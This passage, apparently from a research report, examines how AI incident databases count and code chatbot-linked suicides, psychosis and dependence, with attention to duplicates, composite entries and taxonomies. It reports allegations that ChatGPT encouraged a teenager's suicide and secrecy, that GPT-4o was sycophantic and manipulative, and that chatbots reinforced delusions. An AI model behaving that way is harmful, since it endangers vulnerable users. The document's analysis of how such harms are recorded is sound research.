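The page also named the same three models in December 2026 as in September 2025, so either the OECD kept them or it didn't update the page. The page's history has at least one gap, because OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, two months after the method supposedly began. Another model must have written the first entries' summaries, unless the OECD later regenerated them. Without a dated list of model changes, nobody outside the OECD can tell whether a shift in AIM's labels comes from a change in the news or a change of model.

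### Planned sources

The OECD plans to let outsiders submit incidents and to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, but it had done neither by December 2026, according to the methodology page. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out the common fields that submissions are supposed to follow, but the submission process is still missing. A separate OECD overview, *AI Incidents*, still described the monitor as "not the final product" in September 2026.

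Court rulings would be particularly useful for chatbot-linked deaths. If a court ruled today on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, AIM would pick up the ruling only through news coverage and might label it complementary information.

### How accurate the labels are

There appears to be no published accuracy figure for the method AIM uses now, and the figures for the old method are of limited help. The OECD tested its old model on 245 incidents and 94 difficult non-incidents. The model found 90 per cent of the incidents (its recall), or about 220. Of the items it flagged, 89 per cent were real incidents (its precision), which implies about 27 false alarms, or nearly three in ten of the difficult non-incidents.

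Incidents made up 72 per cent of that test, but they are rare in the daily news. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 events are real incidents. A model that found 18 of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 980 would produce 49 false alarms, and its precision would be 27 per cent. The old model was also much worse at sorting harms than at finding incidents. It scored 57 out of 100 for the type of harm on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

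Some current labelling errors are obvious from the entries themselves. One of the 20 entries on AIM's front page in May 2026 was about a Brazilian company whose AI monitoring had reduced motorcycle accidents. The OECD's software labelled this an incident on the grounds that preventing harm fitted the definition. It labelled a South Korean city's planned road-safety system a hazard because the system could plausibly prevent harm. It also labelled a Spanish football league's plan to score referees with AI as a hazard, although there was no specific harm in its explanation. Twenty entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but a human editor would probably have caught these basic mistakes.

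Similar projects have published tests. *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset that software builds from news, reports a precision of 95.5 per cent and a recall of 97.2 per cent for identifying AI risks in a sample of 2,000. MIT had two reviewers independently classify incidents for its incident tracker and settle their disagreements, then compared several language models' classifications with the agreed ones. The OECD could do the same with a few hundred AIM entries. It already uses the monitor's data in its own research, such as *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes.

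Some outside researchers don't take the labels as they are. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to assess the severity of AI harms, uses the AIAAIC Repository instead because AIM often records affected groups inconsistently. *Whose Risks Count?* did use AIM, but first screened each report for actual harm and for an AI system's contribution to it. Merging duplicates then left 6,129 incidents that came only from AIM, about two-thirds of the 9,218 that Mengesha and colleagues had counted some months earlier. The difference includes cases that AIM shared with AIID or AIAAIC, so it doesn't measure labelling errors alone.

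## Duplicate entries and entries that combine several cases

AIM has at least four entries that cover Adam Raine's death, while AIID has one. Most of AIM's extra entries are duplicates, but one is a composite that combines his death with another case. Anyone using entries to count deaths has to correct for both, because duplicates inflate the count and composites lower it.

### How one death became four entries

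AIM's software runs daily on events from the previous one to four days, and it keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage. According to the OECD's methodology page, the software is likely to misclassify later articles about the same event as a separate event.

A chatbot-linked death stays in the news much longer than that. A family sues, the company responds, a judge holds a hearing, and a legislator cites the case in support of a bill. Each step can bring a new round of articles, often months after the last. The Raine entries follow this pattern:

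| Date of AIM entry | What was in the news | How the entry covers Raine |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | His parents' lawsuit | Names him and covers only his death |
| 30 August 2025 | A murder-suicide in Connecticut | Adds an unnamed teenager, probably Raine |
| 25 November 2025 | OpenAI's denial of responsibility | Describes him without naming him |
| 20 April 2026 | His mother's campaign for new laws | Names him and covers only his death |

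The November entry is almost certainly about Raine. The OECD's summary describes a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in California, and OpenAI's defence is the one it used against the Raines. The 30 August entry is less certain, since its summary mentions only a teenager whom ChatGPT allegedly gave information about suicide methods and encouraged to keep secrets. The Raines made the same allegations in their lawsuit, which had been in the news all week. Other entries may also cover Raine without naming him.

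The November and April articles didn't join the first entry because it was already 90 days old in November and 236 days old in April, past the four-day limit. That limit doesn't fully explain why AIM created new entries for them. AIM also compares each new event with the ten closest existing summaries, and this check should have caught at least the November entry, which was about the same lawsuit as the first.

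It probably failed for one of two reasons. By then AIM had many summaries about ChatGPT and suicide, so the original Raine entry may not have been among the ten closest. Or the model may have received the right entry but classified a company's legal defence, or a proposed law, as a different event from the filing of a lawsuit. These are separate news events, but the methodology page doesn't specify whether the model should match the harm or the news about it.

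The check may sometimes work. The OECD's first Raine entry includes an article from 1 September, five days after the entry's date, so the software may have grouped a later event with it.

The OECD's entry of 30 August, *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths*, combines two cases. Five of its six Chinese-language articles are about the Connecticut technology executive who killed his mother and himself, and the sixth is about the teenager. The sixth article appeared on 2 September, too late for the four-day period of the first Raine entry, which may be why it was grouped with coverage of a different case.

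The generated summary refers to "two separate incidents", yet AIM counts the entry as one. The explanation of why it is an incident covers only the Connecticut case. The entry lists "Children" among the affected stakeholders, presumably because of the teenager, so a search for harm to children would return an entry that is mostly about a 56-year-old man and his mother.

Duplicates can also count a death in the wrong year. Adam Raine died in April 2025, but the OECD's AIM dates entries by news coverage, so its entry on his mother's campaign adds one to the 2026 total. The AIID dates his entry by his death, regardless of later coverage.

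### From 77 matches to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how much these problems affect a count. They first asked in how many conversations a US user sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. They then searched both databases for matching cases from 2024 and 2025.

AIM has no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, so they downloaded its entries in batches and joined them together. They used three of AIM's preset filters:

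- The incident took place in the United States.
- The system's task was "interaction support/chatbots" or "content generation".
- The harm was death, physical injury or psychological harm.

This search produced eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were about actual self-harm or the resulting lawsuits, or were composite entries about chatbots' tendency to give bad answers about self-harm. After removing duplicates and composites, Mengesha and colleagues had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. They counted four harms in the three 2025 cases, probably because one was a murder-suicide.

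AIID had two matches for 2024, both suicides of individuals. Its 12 matches for 2025 comprised six individual cases, three safety tests and three composites. Leaving out the tests and composites changes the growth rate in AIID as well:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
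| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

The cleaning removed 74 of AIM's 77 matches for 2025, or 96 per cent, and reduced AIM's increase from almost tenfold to threefold. AIID's individual cases also tripled, but the numbers are too small for this agreement between the databases to mean much. One more case in 2024 would have cut AIM's growth from three times to one and a half.

Chance alone could easily produce such increases. If each case were equally likely to fall in either year, at least three of AIM's four cases would fall in 2025 about 31 per cent of the time, and at least six of AIID's eight would do so about 14 per cent of the time.

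To guard against this, Mengesha and colleagues specify that their software should report insufficient evidence instead of a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. AIID had only two for 2024, and AIM had only one after cleaning. The database figures therefore give only weak support to their main estimate, which they calculated from OpenAI's published percentages and from data on user numbers and web traffic, although Mengesha and colleagues describe the two as pointing in the same direction.

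In AIID, composites had their largest effect on the number of harms. The three for 2025 were based on:

- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters
- OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts
- an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide

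The researchers' software gave each entry a range for the number of harms it covered. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the 2025 total came from OpenAI's estimate and the assessment of chatbot characters. A researcher could therefore get 12, six or more than 10,000 from the same AIID entries, depending on whether they counted entries, individual cases or estimated harms.

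A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did the matching in AIID. By default, its input was an incident's title, description and named parties, without the attached reports. It checked the people and the harm separately, and an incident was a full match only if both fitted the question.

Mengesha and colleagues compared the model's judgements on chatbot cases with those of four people, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.81 between the model and a person, and 0.68 between two people. They call the comparison a sanity check because it was small, and they suspect that one perfect score came from a rater seeing the model's labels.

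The AIM recount is harder to check. Mengesha and colleagues say that a language model analyzed the downloaded AIM entries, but also that they used their language-model assessor only on AIID. They don't identify the three remaining cases for 2025 or report how many of the 74 discarded matches were duplicates and how many were composites. Three of the four entries on Raine date from 2025 and appear to fit the filters, so his death alone could account for three of the 77 matches.

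The filter for US incidents may also have let in foreign cases. In June 2026, Kristie Carrier, a Canadian mother, sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) places the incident in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Nothing in the generated summary suggests that the daughter lived there. If AIM made the same mistake in 2025, some of the 77 matches may have concerned people outside the United States.

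### AIID's rules for repeated events

AIID's basic rule for avoiding duplicates is to add later sources on an event as further reports of the same incident, even if they add victims or correct the figures. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice belongs with the original incident. By the same reasoning, news of Maria Raine's campaign belongs with Incident 1192.

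If editors find two entries for one event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other, so that old citations still work. The OECD's methodology page doesn't describe a way to merge two entries already in AIM.

Separate events that resemble each other are harder to handle. AIID has rules for four situations, and the examples here are hypothetical:

| Situation | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
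| Same incident | The sources describe the same underlying event | A judge holds a hearing on a death that AIID already covers |
| Variant | A distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm | A chatbot reinforces a second user's delusions in much the same way as the first user's |
| Related incident | The events share something important, such as an actor or a lawsuit, but fail the variant test | One law firm sues two companies over two deaths |
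| Campaign and constituent event | One bounded operation includes an event that is useful to record separately | Blackmailers use a chatbot on many teenagers, and one of them dies |

A campaign and a single event within it can each have an entry, and one report can support both. Editors should link the two as related incidents rather than treat one as a duplicate. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating an entry for every post or target just to increase the number of records. To have its own entry, the smaller event needs its own documentation and must be worth finding separately.

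McGregor and colleagues proposed variants in 2022, mainly to save labour, because every new incident takes an editor's time and creates work for the people who classify it. Their example was a facial recognition system that repeatedly misidentified Palestinians at checkpoints. If editors wrote up every case in depth, they would soon run out of time, but if they ignored the repeats, the database would understate the problem. Treating each repeat as a variant would let them collect the cases under the first incident with much less work.

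McGregor and colleagues expected text and image generators to need the same treatment, because they can produce thousands of unreported incidents with similar causes and harms. They also proposed numbering the variants so that each could be cited. A first variant of the Raine case, for example, would be AIID:1192.1.

Applying the variant rule literally to suicides would hide deaths. Sophie Rottenberg, Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin all confided in ChatGPT and died by suicide. If the system, causes and harms were similar enough, two of these deaths would be recorded as variants of the third, and a researcher counting incident numbers would find one incident for three deaths.

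AIID instead gives each of them a separate number. Atherton and McGregor allow this when treating an event as a variant would obscure distinct people, places, institutional responses or historical importance. That exception will cover almost any death of a named person.

Whether the two cases involved the same system is also debatable. The Raine entry lists GPT-4o. According to the AI Incident Database's note on Shamblin, which draws on the lawsuit and CNN's investigation, his conversations intensified after OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo with memory. Both cases involved the same system if "system" means ChatGPT, but they may not have if it means the underlying model. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

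Some cases are difficult under any set of rules. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), reviewed more than 750 incidents and identified four recurring problems:

- **Time:** It can be unclear when a harm began or ended.
- **Multiplicity:** One system can harm many people in nearly the same way. A popular chatbot has millions of users, so even a small chance of failure can affect thousands.
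- **Aggregate harm:** A system may harm a group or a whole society without visible harm to any individual.
- **Uncertainty:** Some facts are unavailable or lost, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system.

Paeth and colleagues illustrate the problem of time with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. A database could record the whole scandal as one event or record a separate incident for each family. They see a case for both and don't choose. The choice is easier for chatbot-linked deaths, since each death has its own date, victim and conversations.

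Paeth and colleagues point out that news organisations sometimes merge incidents into a larger story and leave out the details that separate entries need. An article might report that a chatbot harmed "several families" but name only one victim. Even a careful editor could create at most one individual entry from that article.

AIID also seems to have become stricter about aggregate harm. In 2025, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexes harms to society as incidents, whereas Version 2 of the guide classifies aggregate patterns as issues. The earlier policy may explain how OpenAI's estimate became an incident. If editors follow the new rule, in future AIID will have fewer entries that combine several cases, and a comparison with 2025 could show a fall in mental-health incidents caused only by the change in policy.

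### Seven lawsuits filed on one day

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California state courts. Jacqueline So (2025) reports in *OpenAI inundated with suits accusing ChatGPT of assisting suicide* that they were acting for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The other three suits allege severe psychological breakdowns, including delusions and psychotic episodes, according to Deepfake Watch's *The AI Chatbot Death Toll Is Mounting*.

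The suits had the same lawyers, defendant and central allegation, which was that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. But they concerned seven people who were harmed separately, so a database that counts harmful events should list seven incidents. A database that counts news events might reasonably list one.

AIM has at least two entries on the seven lawsuits. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), dated 6 November, covers all seven and mentions the four suicides. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers them again five days later, just outside the four-day period. Both summaries describe seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California over suicides and mental-health crises, so it is hard to see how the similarity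 check could have missed the duplicate.

The OECD's *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025) may be a third entry on the seven suits. It is also dated 6 November, but it describes "multiple families" in the United States and Canada, and its generated explanation mentions Character.AI as well as ChatGPT. The entry probably overlaps with those suits, but it doesn't give their number or any names.

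AIID, by contrast, has a separate entry for at least one of the seven. It created an entry for Zane Shamblin on 8 November, and its *Zane Shamblin* page links him only to that incident, with one report. His parents' suit appears to be part of the group. A CNN story on the website of KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, reports that they sued in San Francisco on a Thursday, and 6 November was a Thursday. AIM doesn't seem to have a separate entry for him. AIID may also have entries for some of the other six.

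Version 2 of AIID's guide would support a separate entry for each of the seven if a source gave enough detail. Editors could link them as related incidents because the lawyers coordinated the lawsuits. They would have little reason to add an umbrella entry under the campaign rule, because that rule is for a coordinated operation with common actors, tools, targets and aims, and nobody alleges that anyone coordinated the harms.

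When a family sues alone, AIM gives the death its own entry, as it did for Carrier's daughter. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) is likewise only about Christian Faith Madison, who was 29. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387* also covers a lone lawsuit, filed in January 2026 by the mother of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man. If Madison's family had joined six others, AIM would probably have included her in a composite entry. Whether a death gets its own entry in AIM can therefore depend on how lawyers file the case.

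The number of entries should depend on the number of events, not the number of lawsuits. By September 2026, 37 suits in California accused OpenAI of failing to act on warnings before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that left eight people dead. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) covers all 37 in one entry, which is correct because they concern one event. AIM also combined the seven suits of November 2025 into one entry, although they concern seven events.

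### How cleaning the data can lose deaths

AIM's two entries on the seven suits are duplicates of each other, and each is also a composite. Removing both kinds of entry, as Mengesha and colleagues did, takes the seven cases out of the count altogether:

| Way of counting the seven suits | Result |
|---|---|
| AIM entries that clearly cover them | 2 |
| After merging duplicates | 1 |
| After also removing composites | 0 |
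| People whose harm the suits concern | 7 |
| People who died | 4 |

Something like this probably happened in the recount. AIM's 2025 entries cover at least six cases (Raine's death, the Connecticut murder-suicide and the four suicides in the November lawsuits), but only three remained after cleaning. The filters or the wording of the question may have excluded some of them, but deleting composites without first separating the people in them would produce the same kind of gap. AIID, a much smaller database, had six individual cases for that year.

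The figure of three is therefore useful evidence of how repetitive AIM's entries are, but it almost certainly undercounts the people whose cases AIM covers.

Duplicates and composites won't reliably cancel each other out. Suppose one person dies in the first year, and repeated news coverage of the case produces four AIM entries. In the second year, ten people die and their families sue together, which produces one entry. Entries fall from four to one while deaths rise from one to ten. Removing the duplicates and composites would leave a count of one death in the first year and none in the second.

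A better method would be to split each composite entry into the individuals it covers, match those individuals across entries, and count each person once. This is practical for the November lawsuits because the complaints are public and each concerns a particular person. It is harder when an entry gives few details. The teenager in the entry of 30 August is probably Adam Raine, but a researcher who had only that summary couldn't tell whether to merge him with Raine or count him as another death.

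## How suicide, psychosis and dependence are coded as harms

Once a case has an entry, a person or a language model records what kind of harm it involved. AIM codes Adam Raine's death as both physical and psychological harm. Researchers use such codes to find and count cases, as Mengesha and colleagues did with AIM.

The codes work best for deaths. None of the main schemes has a separate category for psychosis, and relying too heavily on a chatbot can get the same code as being admitted to a psychiatric ward.

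### The OECD's types and levels of harm

Perset and Aranda list seven types of harm: physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, harm to the public interest and harm to human rights. One incident can involve several. For physical harm, they cite a safety standard that grades injuries as slight, moderate or severe. They give no grades for psychological harm, noting only that it "can be more difficult to assess and quantify than physical harm".

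Without severity grades, it is hard to judge how severe a psychosis is. A suicide is a "serious AI incident" because someone died, but a psychotic episode qualifies only if it amounts to "serious harm to the health of a person". Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious, so two countries could classify the same hospital admission differently. Perset and Aranda also allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, which might suit a dependence that deepens over months, but they set no threshold.

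The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory ones include the type of harm, its severity and how the AI system is related to the incident. People submitting a report can choose several types of harm, and an optional field records the number of deaths and injuries.

In the earlier paper, Perset and Aranda suggested recording whether a harm is reversible and whether it happens once or builds up over time. The form includes neither distinction, though together they would separate most of the cases here, since death is irreversible, a psychotic episode may pass, and dependence usually develops gradually.

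In the 2025 paper, the OECD describes AIM's own severity field as "mostly related to physical harm" and lists its levels as hazard, injury and death. A hospital admission for psychosis would fit that scale only if "injury" included mental illness. The newer label "AI incident" covers such an admission, but AIM also applies it to Raine's death, so the label doesn't distinguish a temporary illness from a death.

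### CSET's tangible and intangible harms

The most detailed harm scheme on AIID comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The scheme distinguishes tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. According to Paeth and colleagues, intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms or cultural context.

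A suicide is clearly a tangible harm, but psychosis is harder to classify because other people can observe only part of it. They can see that a man has stopped sleeping and is shouting at his neighbours, but not his belief that the neighbours are spying on him.

The field definitions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page allow annotators to record deaths and injuries only when the harm is to "Physical health/safety". Every reported injury in that category counts, and the page gives a scraped elbow as an example. Psychosis that put someone in a psychiatric ward for two weeks would not count as an injury unless the annotators treated it as a harm to physical health.

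None of the fields for intangible harm is specifically for psychological harm. In these fields, annotators record whether an incident affected access to public services, violated rights, involved discrimination, disproportionately affected a minor or involved "detrimental content". Detrimental content includes the promotion of self-harm and eating disorders, so it would cover a chatbot that encouraged suicide. It fits a chatbot that agreed with a user's delusions less well, although an annotator might call the replies misinformation.

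Annotators also record whether a recognisable group experienced the intangible harm. This makes more sense for discrimination than for harm to an individual, such as a woman who has stopped seeing her friends.

CSET's scheme handles tests and studies well. It has separate fields for whether an incident was a test, who carried out the test and whether the conditions were controlled. The safety test of Meta's chatbot, which AIID files as Incident 1200, would probably count as a test in operational conditions. Another field marks incidents that are about a report or study and describe no instance of injury, which might cover OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis. A researcher could use these fields to exclude both entries from a count of people harmed.

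### MIT's risk categories

AIID and the MIT tracker both use two classification schemes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks that researchers have described. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains how Mylius used a language model to apply both schemes to all of AIID.

The causal taxonomy codes who or what was responsible for the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Only the timing is easy to code for Raine's death. His parents' account would assign responsibility to the AI system, while OpenAI's claim that he misused the product would assign it to a human. Intent is equally hard to code, because suicide is an intentional act by the person who dies, even if nobody at the company intended the death.

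The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 23 subdomains. Suicide, psychosis and dependence would all most likely fall under human–computer interaction, which has a subdomain for overreliance and unsafe use. That subdomain describes emotional dependence fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the user died. Mylius points out that the domains describe types of risk rather than types of harm, so they have no category for loss of life.

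He therefore added a severity scale with ten categories, based on CSET's scheme. Five cover physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover privacy, unequal treatment, toxic content, democratic norms, and human or civil rights.

This list, from April 2025, has no category for psychological harm. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that he has invented a new source of energy, and he spends his savings on it before his family takes him to hospital with psychosis. Coders could record the lost savings but would have no obvious category for the psychosis.

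The AIAAIC Repository has a taxonomy that its founder, Charlie Pownall, helped develop for a broader public. Like the OECD's list, it has separate categories for physical and psychological harm.

### Three cases under each scheme

The differences are easier to see with the same three cases. The first is Raine's death. The second is a hypothetical man who comes to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him, and spends two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. The third is the hypothetical woman who talks to a companion chatbot for six hours a night and gradually stops seeing her friends.

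Codes marked "found" appear in AIM's entries on Raine. All the others are readings of the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | Suicide | Delusions and hospital | Dependence without a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, harm type | Physical (death); psychological (found) | Psychological | Psychological |
| AIM, severity | AI incident (found) | AI incident | AI incident or AI hazard |
| OECD 2025 framework, harm type | Physical; psychological | Psychological | Psychological |
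| OECD 2025 framework, severity | Serious incident | Incident or serious incident | Incident or hazard |
| CSET | Tangible harm, one death | Unclear | No tangible harm; intangible harm possible |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; intent unclear; after deployment | AI; unintentional; after deployment | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Human–computer interaction | Human–computer interaction | Human–computer interaction |
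| Tracker's severity scale, 2025 | Physical harm | No clear category | No clear category |
| AIAAIC | Physical; psychological | Psychological | Psychological |

The man in hospital and the woman at home have the same codes in five of the nine rows, and neither has a clear category on Mylius's scale. A researcher looking for psychosis in AIM would have to filter for psychological harm and then read every summary, because the filter would also return suicides and any other case in which someone suffered distress.

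Suicide coding is affected most by whether a scheme forces a choice between physical and psychological harm. AIM's current codes allow both, but its old scheme allowed only one, so a search for physical harm would have missed any suicide coded as psychological. Under CSET's rule on counting deaths, annotators who don't code a suicide as physical harm have to record that nobody died, which encourages them to choose the physical category.

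For dependence, the main difficulty is deciding whether harm has occurred. A user might describe the chatbot as the best part of her day, while her sister sees someone who has lost all her friends. Paeth and colleagues describe this as a general problem with intangible harms, where it is often hard to know whether a harm definitely happened or only could have.

### Who assigns the codes

Coverage and checking vary a great deal between the schemes:

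| Scheme | Who assigns the codes | Share coded | Published accuracy or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Two people, working independently | 214 of more than 750 AIID incidents in 2024 | No agreement figure found |
| MIT tracker | Claude Sonnet, a language model | All of AIID in April 2025 | About 20% of incidents had severity ratings off by one or two points; no sample size |
| AIM | o3-mini, a language model | Entries added since November 2024; older ones in progress | None found for the current method |

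CSET's process is the most careful. Two annotators classify each incident independently, other people review their work, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and more specific questions reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They don't give an agreement score. The name "CSETv1_Annotator-1" suggests that AIID stores the two sets of answers separately. If so, an outsider could calculate the score.

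Coding incidents this carefully limits how many CSET can cover. The 214 coded incidents were less than 29 per cent of AIID in 2024, and they can't include Raine, Sophie Rottenberg or Zane Shamblin, who all died the following year. If CSET had coded nothing since, it would have covered about 15 per cent of the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026. CSET's codes are therefore little use for tracking the rise in chatbot cases, even though its scheme includes some of the best questions.

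Mylius could code the whole database for the tracker because a language model read the reports. The model first summarised each incident, identified the harms and assigned the MIT categories. It then rated the severity of those harms without seeing the original reports, because commentary in them had led to errors. The tracker also stores a short reason for each decision, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

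Mylius's figure of about 20 per cent comes from spot-checks against human ratings, and he says some incidents differed by much more than two points. Disagreements were more common in qualitative categories, such as toxic content, than in quantitative ones. He calls the tool a proof of concept and its trends "illustrative". MIT later compared the output of several models with codes that two reviewers had agreed on.

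The OECD's methodology page gives no such figure for AIM's harm types. The older system's low score can't be applied to AIM, which uses a different model and different categories.

A model could score well overall and still code mental-health cases poorly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents involve psychological harm and a model never uses that code. It would be right about this category 95 per cent of the time but miss all 50 cases. A useful test would include enough suicides, psychotic episodes and cases of dependence to score each separately.

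### How categories drift in later research

Researchers who reuse incident data often re-sort it to suit their own questions. The OECD, for example, grouped AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including health and child safety. Coverage of Raine's death could fit either theme, while coverage of an adult's psychosis would fit only health.

The categories can also correspond less closely to what happened. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 cases from published reports and used them to test four language models. They assigned three cases each to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide.

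This list mixes conditions with outcomes. Depression is an illness and suicide is an act, so one person can belong in both categories. Several of the placements are surprising:

| Case | Category in the study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Depression | He died by suicide |
| A Belgian health researcher in his thirties | Psychosis | He died by suicide |
| The Connecticut technology executive | Suicide | He killed his mother and himself |
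| A 35-year-old Florida man | Addiction and homicide | Police shot him dead |
| A 21-year-old who broke into Windsor Castle | Homicide and psychosis | Police arrested him and a court jailed him |
| A 28-year-old caregiver | Depression | He or she became distressed when an AI companion went offline for three days |

At least five people on the full list died by suicide, but only three of them are in the suicide category. The homicide category has no confirmed killing by a user. Its three cases are the Florida man, the man at Windsor Castle, and a teenager whose chatbot allegedly called killing his parents reasonable. The only person on the list who killed someone else, the Connecticut man, is in the suicide category.

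Some of these choices can be explained. The Belgian man had reportedly come to believe that he should sacrifice himself to limit climate change, so psychosis may describe his state of mind. The Florida man had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and became violent towards his father and the police. But anyone who counted the categories as outcomes would wrongly record that the Belgian man survived and that the Florida man killed someone.

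The caregiver's case is the closest on the list to emotional dependence without a crisis, but it is listed under depression. The addiction category sounds more suitable, but it contains the cases of two people who died and a boy who began to harm himself.

The 18 rows also describe fewer than 18 separate cases. The Florida man and the Windsor Castle intruder each appear twice, which leaves 16 at most. Three rows about American teenagers, one each under addiction, depression and homicide, cite news stories that seem to cover one lawsuit, so all three may concern the same boy in Texas, which would leave 14 cases.

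Some of the 18 cases that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues list have no identified victim. The three anorexia cases are a group of harmful characters on Character.AI, an eating-disorder helpline's chatbot that gave dieting advice, and a test in which researchers posed as vulnerable young people. The test would probably count as an issue, not an incident, under AIID's current guide. Yet Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that chatbot interactions "demonstrably contributed" to severe outcomes in all 18 cases. In their table, they are more cautious about Raine and attribute the claim to his family.

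The categories affected the tests that followed. GPT-5 turned each row into 120 invented scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, for a total of 2,160. The two men who appear twice therefore account for 480 scenarios, or 22 per cent. The scenarios in each category followed that category's clinical model of how a crisis develops. Those based on the Connecticut man's case followed a theory of suicide, although the reports about him centred on paranoia.

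The study's clustering analysis used software to group the scenarios by similarity. It placed 105 of the roughly 360 scenarios labelled as suicide in a group about delusions of being threatened. Those 105 may well have come from the Connecticut case.

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, then judged whether each chatbot reply would improve or worsen the situation. Of the replies it didn't rate neutral, it rated 34.1 per cent as harmful in the suicide category, 49.6 per cent in psychosis and 54.7 per cent in homicide. The suicide and psychosis categories both contain scenarios based on a man who was reportedly delusional and died by suicide, so these figures don't show that chatbots handle suicidal users better than psychotic ones.

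Three of the four models did much worse at the fifth and most extreme stage of a crisis. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues interpret this as a failure to cope with severe cases, but only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and homicide was already one of the two worst categories. The fourth stage mixed five categories, because the suicide scenarios ended at the third. The drop may therefore come partly from comparing homicide alone with that mix.

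The study used the cases as templates for possible failures, not as a count of harms. Its labels become a bigger problem if someone copies them into a database or cites the paper for the number of chatbot-linked homicides.

### Three questions that need separate codes

Much of this confusion comes from using one code to record what happened to the person, what the chatbot did, and how strongly the two are connected. "Psychosis" might refer to a user's diagnosis, a chatbot's tendency to agree with delusions, or a theory about why someone died.

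CSET's scheme goes furthest in separating harm from AI's link to it. Annotators first decide whether tangible harm occurred, without considering whether AI was involved. In a separate field, they answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. They can therefore record a death as certain and still answer "maybe" on its link to a chatbot.

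The definition of "yes" is fairly loose. Annotators can choose it when the system's behaviour is directly linked to the outcome and a different response might have prevented it. AIID's but-for test, which is whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, is more demanding. In the Raine case, one CSET annotator could reasonably choose "yes" because of the chat logs, and another could choose "maybe" because OpenAI disputes the claim.

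CSET's codes for what the system did suit chatbots less well. They include three levels of autonomy, from a system that acts without simultaneous human oversight to one that only gives information to a person, who then decides what to do. A chatbot writes its replies without anyone checking them, but the user decides how to act on them, so both ends of the scale seem to apply.

A second scheme on AIID, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, describes the system in more detail. Its annotators record the technical causes of a failure, mark each as known or potential, and keep the passages that support their choices. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with these codes. They acknowledge that the scheme is awkward to apply to harms that involve no technical failure. A companion chatbot that is warm, attentive and always available may be working as its developer intended when a user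 becomes dependent on it.

The OECD's 2025 form has a mandatory field for how the AI system is connected to the harm, which AIM's list of fields in the same paper lacks. But the field's options mix different kinds of answer. "Direct cause" and "contributing factor" describe the strength of the connection, "failure to act" describes what the system did, and "overreliance and intentional misuse" describes the user. That last option also groups people who came to depend on a chatbot with people who set out to abuse it.

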